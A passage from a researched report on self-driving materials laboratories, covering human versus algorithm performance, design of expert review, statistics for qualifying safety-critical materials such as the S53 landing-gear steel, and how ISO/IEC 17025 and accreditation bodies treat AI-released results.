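| Expert for a short time, then algorithm in the narrowed range | 20%, 43% and 42% |

The estimates for random choice follow from the odds that a single recipe succeeds, which were 0.003% in the full range and 0.27% in the expert's. At $2,000 for a batch of one, $105,000 buys 52 recipes, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

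$$1-(1-0.00003)^{52} \approx 0.16\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-(1-0.0027)^{52} \approx 13\%$$

Random guesses within the expert's range would thus beat the expert slightly more often than the best algorithm did when searching the full range. This calculation leaves out the effort the expert put into learning where to look. Much of the expert's value came from knowing which settings to ignore, and software might get some of that knowledge from earlier data or the literature.

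Combining the expert with an algorithm worked best when the expert worked for longer before handing over. With the best algorithm, the median cost then fell to $52,000, about half of what the expert spent alone. The total rose again if the expert handed over any later. Engineers improved quickly at the start but struggled to meet all the requirements at once near the end, where the algorithms chose better recipes.

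The game may exaggerate people's advantage over algorithms. The benchmark is the best result among six engineers, while the algorithms' scores include their unlucky runs. The engineers averaged four recipes per batch, at $1,250 a recipe, while the algorithms submitted one at a time, at $2,000 each. The engineers could also see images of the etched hole, which the algorithms couldn't use. The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching, and a language model trained on text about it might need less help.

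Shields, Stevens and colleagues found the opposite in organic chemistry (*Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, 2021). They also used a game, in which expert chemists and engineers chose conditions for a reaction and received results from real experiments. On average, Bayesian optimization needed fewer experiments than the participants did, and its results were more consistent. One likely reason for the difference is that this game used a prepared set of reaction conditions, so someone had already done much of the work of narrowing the options. Benjamin Shields still designed the software so that chemists could add what they know about a reaction, according to Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021).

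A 2025 review of polymer laboratories, *The Alchemist, the Scientist, and the Robot*, states that people and AI working together outperform either alone. Results from the etching game support this only when the handover is well timed. Neither game tested whether anyone could spot a misidentified product.

### When the expert's advice is wrong

Even roughly correct advice can make a model worse. In *Human-In-the-Loop for Bayesian Autonomous Materials Phase Mapping*, Adams, McDannald and colleagues (2023) simulated a search using real diffraction data from films of iron, gallium and palladium. Each trial began with five randomly chosen compositions, from which the software drew a map of the phases. In some trials, the software also received a hint, which was an approximate drawing of either a boundary between phases or a region with the same phases throughout.

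The researchers scored each map with the Fowlkes–Mallows index,

$$\text{FMI} = \sqrt{\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\times\frac{TP}{TP+FN}}$$

where TP is the number of pairs of compositions correctly grouped together, FP the number wrongly grouped together, and FN the number wrongly separated. A perfect map scores 1.

| Hint | Trials | Median score | Chance that a trial with the hint beats one without |
|---|---|---|---|
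| None | 500 | 0.54 | – |
| Region | 500 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Boundary | 500 | 0.53 | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the published test statistics and counts a tie as half a win. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The boundary made the map slightly worse, possibly because the method treats all compositions on one side of the boundary as more alike, when one side could easily contain several of the five phase regions the software expected.

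The software combines the hint with its own estimate by adding two measures of how alike compositions i and j are:

$$K = \beta_x\,k(x_i,x_j) + \beta_v\,g(v_i,v_j)$$

The first term is larger for compositions that are close together. In the second term, g is 1 if the hint puts both compositions on the same side and 0 if it doesn't. A person who is unsure can choose a small β_v, and the hint also matters less as measurements accumulate. But choosing β_v well requires people to know how reliable they are, since someone who is confidently wrong will choose a large value.

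Adams and colleagues also let the user mark a region to explore, which the software can either favour or search exclusively. In the earlier example of three furnace temperatures, the scores were 74 at 800 °C, 82 at 900 °C and 70 at 1,000 °C. Suppose an expert wrongly believes that 1,000 °C is best and adds 15 points to its score, raising it to 85. The laboratory tests 1,000 °C and gets a yield of 40%. The uncertainty shrinks to 2, and the score falls to 44, or 59 with the bonus. The laboratory then moves on to 900 °C, having lost one experiment. If the expert had instead ruled out everything below 950 °C, the laboratory would never have tried 900 °C. Strict limits make sense for safety, but a guess about where the best material lies should only be a bonus that later results can outweigh.

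### Bias, disagreement and deference

Chemists' habits can also narrow a search. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues studied reactions that form metal oxides around organic molecules called amines. Published work relied heavily on a few popular amines, but in 548 randomly generated experiments, an ingredient's popularity did not correlate with success. Models trained on a smaller set of random experiments also predicted outcomes better than models trained on a larger set that people had chosen.

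This is consistent with the etching game, where experience was valuable because almost every random recipe failed. Random experiments are more useful where a reasonable proportion of them work. Automation doesn't remove the bias, because software that learns recipes from the literature, as the A-Lab's does, also learns from chemists' habits.

In a study of how large metal-oxide clusters crystallize, *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates*, two human experimenters used strategies that differed significantly from each other and from the algorithm's. The researchers link these differences to personal and chemical biases, though two people are too few to show how much chemists vary in general.

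The closest evidence on human checking comes from round robins, in which many laboratories analyse the same samples. Madsen, Scarlett and colleagues reported one in 2001 for the International Union of Crystallography. The laboratories varied a great deal in how well they measured the amounts of each compound, even in three-compound mixtures chosen to cause few problems, partly because analysts made mistakes in Rietveld refinement. The test concerned the amounts of phases more than their identity, but it means that a program isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with an expert about a mixture.

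Tired reviewers probably miss more, but there is little evidence on how much. Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues (2024), in *The future of self-driving laboratories*, list fatigue, human error and variable technique among the weaknesses of conventional laboratories but do not measure them.

The best evidence on deference to software comes from medicine. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in the journal *Radiology*, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from AI. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Reading a diffraction pattern is a different task, and a crystallographer can test a suggested structure by calculating its pattern, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any review in which experts see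 the software's answer first, including the double review of the Precursor Genome.

### What makes a review useful

Reviewers should reach their own answer before they see the software's. They could start with the measured pattern and the list of ingredients, write down the phases they think are present, and then compare their answer with the software's.

When two people review independently, the laboratory can also estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 40 wrong labels in a batch, a colleague finds 30, and 24 are on both lists (the numbers are invented). The colleague caught 24 of the 40 errors that the other reviewer found, or 60%. If that rate holds for the whole batch, the 30 errors are 60% of the total:

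$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Together the two reviewers found 46 errors, so an estimated four remain. If both reviewers start from the software's label, they will tend to miss the same errors, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither reviewer could detect, such as a wrong claim that a compound is ordered when diffraction can't show whether it is.

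Reviewers also need the raw data. SARA-H's detector records two-dimensional images, which software reduces to a single curve for each point on the film. Uneven rings in an image indicate aligned grains, but an expert who has only the curve could mistake the distorted peaks for a different phase.

If each reading takes half an hour, as assumed earlier, five independent readings a day would take two and a half hours and cover about a quarter of the A-Lab's output. A laboratory could choose some of the five from the patterns the software flags as doubtful and the rest at random.

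When a reviewer rejects a label, the rejection has to change what the laboratory does next. If the label stays in the surrogate model's training data, the search continues as if the label were correct. The reviewer should preferably be someone who didn't steer the campaign, because a chemist who has spent 50 experiments trying to make one phase may be too ready to see it in the diffraction pattern.

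A laboratory can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to real baggage scans. A self-driving laboratory could give its reviewers 20 results with plausible wrong labels, such as a predicted compound in place of a known one with similar peaks, while keeping those labels out of the search. If the reviewers catch 14, their detection rate is about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. Even if they catch all 20, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the rate is above 86%. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because absurd labels would be too easy to spot.

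The laboratory can run the same test on a second analysis program. If the program catches more of the planted errors than the reviewers do, with no more false alarms, the laboratory can use it for that check and give the reviewers more time to look for errors it misses.

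## What safety-critical use of a material requires before approval

Even a campaign that labels every sample correctly shows only how a few small samples behaved when tested. An engineer designing landing gear needs to know how weak the weakest future batch of a steel might be, and how the steel will hold up after years of loads, heat and moisture. Qualification supplies that evidence through documented tests.

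For airliners, the basic requirement is in section 25.603 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules (2024 edition). If the failure of a part could affect safety, experience or tests must establish that its material is suitable and durable, and the material must conform to an approved specification. The specification matters because test results apply only to material made in the same way. Other uses add their own tests. Reactor steels are tested for embrittlement by neutrons, pressure vessels for the soundness of their welds, and batteries for their ability to survive thousands of charges and some abuse without catching fire.

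Most self-driving laboratories don't make enough material to begin the tests required for approval. Fei and colleagues made half a gram per sample, while the narrow middle section of a steel bar used for tensile testing, 6 mm across and 30 mm long, weighs almost 7 grams.

### The best result of a search is partly luck

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 materials that all have exactly the same strength, and its measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that every reading falls below the average plus zσ is Φ(z)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single reading does. This reaches one half when Φ(z) = 0.9931, or z = 2.46. The highest reading occasionally lands much further out, so its mean is a little larger:

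$$E[z_{\max}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 100\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{99}\,dz \approx 2.51$$

where φ is the normal density. If the true strength is 1,900 megapascals (MPa) and σ is 20 MPa, the winner will appear to have about 1,950 MPa. A second measurement of it will average 1,900 MPa, although nobody made a mistake.

In a real search, the candidates' true strengths differ. If they are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead is real. With τ and σ both at 20 MPa, the best of 100 readings lies about 71 MPa above the average, but a repeat test of that candidate would on average lie only about 35 MPa above it. Bayesian optimization reduces the problem somewhat, because its surrogate model smooths out noise and the software often tests similar recipes. But any laboratory that reports its highest single reading will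 tend to overstate the material's strength.

Among 352 equally good candidates, the best would appear about 2.9 standard deviations above average by chance, and the agents of Fei and colleagues could not repeat a recipe. The remedy is to make the top-scoring material again from fresh ingredients and report only the new measurements. Averaging the old measurement with one new one would leave half of the chance advantage in the result. Remeasuring the original specimen removes less of that advantage than making a new one, because the synthesis varies too. The runners-up are also worth repeating, since one of them may be better.

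### One steel from computer design to landing gear

Ferrium S53 is a corrosion-resistant steel that the Illinois company QuesTek Innovations designed on a computer. The US Air Force wanted it for landing gear because the conventional steels used there need a coating of cadmium, which is toxic. FlightGlobal reported that QuesTek developed the alloy in under a year for $100,000, compared with the years and millions of dollars such work normally takes, and that the first melt met about 90% of the target specification.

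The steps after the design took much longer. The dates below come from slides by Olson (2011), from *Surface Finishing and Repair Issues for Sustaining New Military Aircraft*, and from SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental technology programmes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | The landing-gear programme starts |
| February 2006 | Engineers complete a forging demonstration |
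| January and December 2007 | Two steelmakers become commercial suppliers |
| January 2008 | SAE, a standards body, publishes the specification, AMS 5922 |
| April 2008 | A handbook committee is due to consider the proposed minimum properties |
| August 2008 | Landing gear for the A-10 attack aircraft completes qualification |
| August 2009 | Landing gear for the T-38 training aircraft completes its load tests |
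| July 2012 | Inspectors report on pistons that flew on the T-38 |

Testing took only part of those nine years, since programmes also wait for money, suppliers and aircraft. Even so, a faster design step would have saved less than a year.

The steel specification AMS 5922 sets both the composition and the process. Carbon must be between 0.19% and 0.23%, and the steelmaker must melt the alloy in a vacuum, remelt it with an electric arc in a vacuum, and then apply two heat treatments. A self-driving laboratory, by contrast, changes the recipe after almost every result during a search. Somebody has to fix the recipe before qualification can start, because results from 50 slightly different recipes don't count as 50 tests of one material.

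The handbook *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization* (MMPDS) lists property values that US aviation authorities accept for design. The submission for the landing gear steel S53 had more than 1,200 data points from ten production heats, or batches of molten steel. *Qualifying Ultrahigh-Strength, Corrosion Resistant Landing Gear Steel for Flight* (Tufts, Kuehmann and Trester, 2007) also describes fatigue tests in several directions through the metal and at several stress levels.

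The Air Force required a full-scale rig test before S53 landing gear could fly on the A-10, even though SERDP-ESTCP considered the steel a very low-risk replacement for the weaker one in the existing gear. For the T-38, a piston identical to the one flown lasted more than ten life-cycles on a laboratory rig, according to Design World. The flight evaluation covered more than 500 landings over 19 months. By the rule of three, 500 landings without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% per landing, which no air force would accept. A flight trial therefore mainly checks for surprises, such as corrosion in places that stayed dry on the rig, and confidence in the steel's strength has to come from specimen and rig tests.

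The S53 pistons resisted corrosion and fatigue better than those made of the old steel. The Air Force nevertheless chose redesigned pistons in the old steel, so a material can do well in tests and still be rejected in favor of a part with a better shape.

### Design allowables and the sample sizes behind them

A design allowable is a statistically guaranteed lower bound on a property. The current US rule, in eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires design values that assure material strength with 99% probability and 95% confidence for parts that carry a load alone and whose failure would make the component lose its structural integrity. Engineers call this an A-basis value. At least 99% of the material should be stronger than this value, and the method used to find it should succeed at least 95% of the time. A B-basis value uses 90% probability with the same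 95% confidence. It applies to redundant structures, in which other members can take over the load if one breaks.

The simplest way to get such a bound is to test n specimens and use the lowest result. Let p be the share of the material that must be stronger than the bound, either 0.90 or 0.99. The method fails only if every specimen happens to come from the strongest share p, because the lowest result is then too high. For independent specimens, the chance of that is pⁿ, and it must not exceed 5%:

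$$p^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

For p = 0.90 this gives 28.4, so the laboratory needs 29 specimens. With 28, the error rate would be 5.2%, just over the limit. For p = 0.99 the formula gives 298.1, so the laboratory needs 299.

This calculation works for any distribution of strengths, but it uses only the lowest value. If strengths follow a normal distribution, the laboratory can instead subtract k standard deviations from the sample mean, with k taken from standard tables. The example assumes a mean of 2,000 MPa and a standard deviation of 20 MPa.

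| Specimens | k for B-basis | B-basis value | k for A-basis | A-basis value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.355 | 1,953 MPa | 3.981 | 1,920 MPa |
| 30 | 1.777 | 1,964 MPa | 3.064 | 1,939 MPa |
| 100 | 1.527 | 1,969 MPa | 2.684 | 1,946 MPa |

Ten specimens are enough to calculate an A-basis value this way, but the result is 26 MPa lower than with 100, so the designer has to make the part heavier. The calculation also assumes that the normal curve still fits far from the middle, where there are few data to check it because a sample of 100 contains, on average, one specimen from the weakest 1%.

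### Why specimens from one batch are not enough

Both calculations assume that each specimen is drawn independently from all the material the factory will ever make. Specimens from one heat share its composition, impurities and cooling, so they resemble each other more than they resemble specimens from other heats.

In an invented example, heats have an average strength of 2,000 MPa, with a standard deviation of 30 MPa between heats and 10 MPa within a heat. A laboratory cuts all 299 of its specimens from one heat that averages 2,030 MPa. About one heat in six is at least that strong. The weakest of the 299 specimens will have a strength of about 2,001 MPa, and the laboratory would report that 99% of the material is stronger than this. In fact, about half of all future specimens would be weaker, and the strength that 99% of the material exceeds is about 1,926 MPa.

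Adding specimens from the same heat wouldn't help. With the same numbers, 300 specimens spread over ten heats give an estimate of average strength only about as precise as 11 fully independent specimens would. Ten heats are also a small sample, with a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none comes from the weakest tenth of heats.

Full-scale heats are expensive, so QuesTek has tried to learn more from fewer of them. Olson describes a method, Accelerated Insertion of Materials, that simulates how variations in composition and processing change a material's properties, then combines the simulations with test data. One simulation of S53 ran 1,000 variations in 12 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. Olson compared the strength allowable predicted from three heats with the one calculated from ten. Gear Technology's *QuesTek gets second alloy approved for aerospace applications* reports that QuesTek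 later predicted the minimum properties of a related steel, M54, from three production heats, and that such values usually require ten. The method is useful for starting a design early. However, the published evidence for it comes largely from QuesTek, which designed S53 and licenses it to the steelmakers. A simulation can also include only the kinds of variation that people thought of.

A self-driving laboratory could do some of this work well, such as repeating a fixed recipe with different bottles of each precursor, in different furnaces and on different days, and recording each sample's history. It can't reproduce what happens in several tonnes of metal, whose centre cools much more slowly than a small crucible does.

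### Fatigue, cracks and ageing

A strong material can still break at a modest load if it contains a crack. For a simple crack of depth a under a stress σ, fracture occurs when σ√(πa) reaches the material's fracture toughness K. If K is 60 MPa√m and the stress is 900 MPa,

$$a = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{60}{900}\right)^2 \approx 0.0014\ \text{m}$$

so a crack of 1.4 mm is enough, even in a steel that would hold 1,900 MPa without one (the numbers are invented and the formula ignores the shape of the part). A search that maximizes strength alone may well find a brittle material, because strength and toughness often trade off against each other.

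Repeated loads can start such a crack and make it grow, even when each load is far below the breaking strength. Fatigue tests therefore vary the stress level and the R-ratio, which is the lowest stress in each cycle divided by the highest. At 20 cycles a second, 10 million cycles take 5.8 days. A plan with three directions, four stress levels, three R-ratios and three repeats needs 108 specimens. If every specimen lasted 10 million cycles, one machine would take about 21 months to test them all. Using robots to change specimens at night would save some time, but buying nine more machines would save far more.

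Ageing is harder to speed up. Laboratories usually raise the temperature and assume that the reaction causing the damage follows the Arrhenius equation, in which the speed-up between temperatures T₁ and T₂ (in kelvins) is

$$\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k_B}\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right]$$

where E_a is the energy barrier of the reaction. For a battery material with a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, going from 25 °C to 45 °C speeds up ageing by a factor of 3.4, so a test representing ten years takes almost three. If the barrier is really 0.4 electronvolts, the same test represents less than eight years. Heat can also start a reaction that would never happen at 25 °C, or hide one that matters more in the cold. Somebody who knows the chemistry has to decide whether the hot test still represents normal use.

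### Automated mechanical and battery tests

Mechanical testing is already highly automated in ordinary commercial laboratories. *ISO/IEC 17025 in the Age of Automation* (2026), from A2LA, a US body that accredits laboratories, describes robotic arms that load every specimen with the same force and alignment, and software that calculates the results. A2LA says this improves repeatability but gives no figures.

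Gongora and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, connected 3D printers, a robot arm and a testing machine, and used software to choose each test as they searched for plastic structures that absorb a lot of energy when crushed. They first tested 600 designs three times each, which gave them a measure of repeatability and a fair baseline. Bayesian optimization needed almost 60 times fewer experiments than a grid search to find high-performing designs. This is good evidence that a machine can run crushing tests unattended and search efficiently, but it can't be used to set allowables, because the search concentrates on the best designs, while an allowable describes the weakest specimens of a single design.

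Battery testing is slow because cells take a long time to wear out. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) predicted each cell's lifetime from its first 100 charging cycles. They searched 224 charging protocols in 16 days and estimated that running every cell to the end would have taken over 500 days. To check the predictions, they then cycled cells under a smaller set of these protocols until the cells wore out. The result is credible because of these full tests, which took time to run. Manufacturers can use such predictions to choose which cells to test fully, but for a new electrolyte they would first have to show that early wear still predicts late failure.

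### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires of a testing laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation bodies send assessors to check whether laboratories meet it. A research laboratory doesn't need accreditation to publish a paper, but customers and regulators often want it from whoever tests a safety-critical material. The *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Working Document* (2017) from PJLA, another US accreditation body, is a clause-by-clause checklist for assessors. The last column applies the main requirements to a self-driving laboratory.

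| Subject | Requirement | Example in a self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Staff can judge the significance of deviations | Somebody can tell a slipping grip from a weak specimen |
| Authorization | The laboratory authorizes people to validate methods, analyse results and release reports | A list shows who may approve a phase identification |
| Method validation | The laboratory tests its own and modified methods as far as their use demands | The analysis program has to identify known mixtures with realistic impurities |
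| Software | The laboratory validates data systems before use, and again whenever they change | A new software version has to pass the same tests as the old one |
| Uncertainty | The laboratory accounts for every significant source, including sampling | The estimate covers how well one scoop represents the crucible |
| Records | The laboratory keeps original data, amendments and the names of those responsible | The first automatic label stays on file after an expert corrects it |
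| Release | Somebody reviews and authorizes results first, and the report identifies who authorized it | An unreviewed file does not go straight to the customer |

The standard treats commercial software in general use as sufficiently validated within the range it was designed for. A2LA warns against relying on this too much and gives an example from tensile tests on plastics. The ASTM D638 method calculates stiffness from a secant, a line from the origin to a point on the stress–strain curve, while ISO 527 uses a chord between two points on the curve. If the stress is 1.6 MPa at a strain of 0.05% and 7.2 MPa at 0.25%, the chord gives 5.6/0.002 = 2,800 MPa and the secant gives 7.2/0.0025 = 2,880 MPa. The software can calculate either one correctly and still report the wrong quantity, and repeating the test would not reveal the error.

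Measurement uncertainty also affects whether a laboratory may state that a material passes. The *ISO/IEC 17025 Standard Application Document* (2024), from the Australian accreditation body NATA, lists several acceptable rules for deciding this. Under the strictest, the result must clear the limit by at least the measurement uncertainty, a check that software can make as well as a person can. If the specified minimum is 1,930 MPa and the laboratory measures 1,940 ± 15 MPa, it can report the number but can't declare a pass under that rule.

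Accreditation is narrower than many customers assume. An accredited laboratory's report must normally state that its results relate only to the items tested, so a perfect report on one specimen doesn't qualify the alloy.

### Whether software may release a result

The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 added the requirement to review and authorize results before release, as NIST's *ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018) shows. PJLA's *Reporting Results* (2022) links this requirement to the clauses on authorizing personnel. NATA requires each laboratory to nominate the people who may release results, and forbids unauthorized results in any report, even a preliminary one.

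These clauses require a responsible person but don't ban automation. They don't specify how long that person must look at each result, or whether that person could approve a set of rules in advance and let software release the results that satisfy them. Medical laboratories, which work to a separate standard, ISO 15189, already do something similar called autoverification, in which software releases routine results that pass preset checks and holds back the rest. Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić explain in *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results* that accredited laboratories must validate the process and assess its risks to patients. Their proposal for doing so drew on past laboratory data and seven specialists. A materials laboratory could argue for the same arrangement for routine hardness tests, but it would have to convince its accreditation body.

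Interpretations are harder to automate under these rules. European Accreditation's *EA 4-23* (2025) repeats the standard's requirement that only authorized personnel release opinions and interpretations. In its answers to laboratories' questions, European Accreditation says that classifying a sample by comparing results with fixed limits is a statement of conformity, but that the classification becomes an opinion if it draws on a qualified person's knowledge and judgement. By that test, "the tensile strength exceeds 1,930 MPa" follows from a rule, while "this powder is the ordered compound" is arguably an opinion whenever the diffraction data have more than one possible explanation.

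Accreditation bodies have recently begun to address AI directly. In June 2025 UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, published *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*. It recommends that organizations make somebody responsible for deciding whether an AI system is fit for purpose, and that they validate the system before use and again after any change that affects the original validation. If the output becomes questionable, they should take the system out of service and check whether earlier results were also wrong. The bulletin mentions keeping a human in the loop only as one possible way to limit over-reliance on AI.

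The version UKAS wrote with its German counterpart, DAkkS, is stricter. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) distinguishes AI that does administrative work, AI that advises, and attempts to delegate decisions to AI. Final decisions on conformity "must not be delegated to an AI system" under current accreditation frameworks. Organizations must also tell their accreditation body when they introduce AI and explain how far they rely on it.

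It is less clear how far this prohibition applies to testing laboratories. A laboratory that certifies a steel as meeting its specification probably makes a decision on conformity, but one that only reports a measured strength does not. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) states that the bulletins introduce no new requirements. The prohibition is therefore the two bodies' reading of existing standards, and a revised standard could change it. According to Quality Magazine, the final draft of ISO/IEC 17024, which covers the certification of people's skills, explicitly permits AI if there is human oversight and control of bias.

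UKAS and DAkkS also point out that a system which keeps learning may need continuous validation. This especially affects self-driving laboratories, because their models usually update after every experiment. The program that produces a reported result should stay at a fixed, validated version, but the model that chooses the next recipe can reasonably keep changing, since a bad choice wastes an experiment without falsifying a result.

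None of these bulletins compares the errors of human approvers with those of software. NATA's *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asserts that human oversight and expert judgement become more important as people rely on automated systems, but it presents no measurements, and NATA has an interest in that claim because it provides assessments by human experts. Standards of this kind are good evidence of who is accountable and what a laboratory must be able to show, but almost no evidence that a person's approval catches more mistakes than a second program would.

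Accountability can still justify requiring a person. If a laboratory certifies a bad batch of steel, somebody has to stop the work, withdraw the certificates, tell the customers and decide when testing may resume, and the customers need to know who that is. That person doesn't have to be the best at detecting errors. ISO/IEC 17025 also lists blind samples among the ways to monitor results, so a laboratory could plant known errors to test both the software and the approver while staying within the standard.
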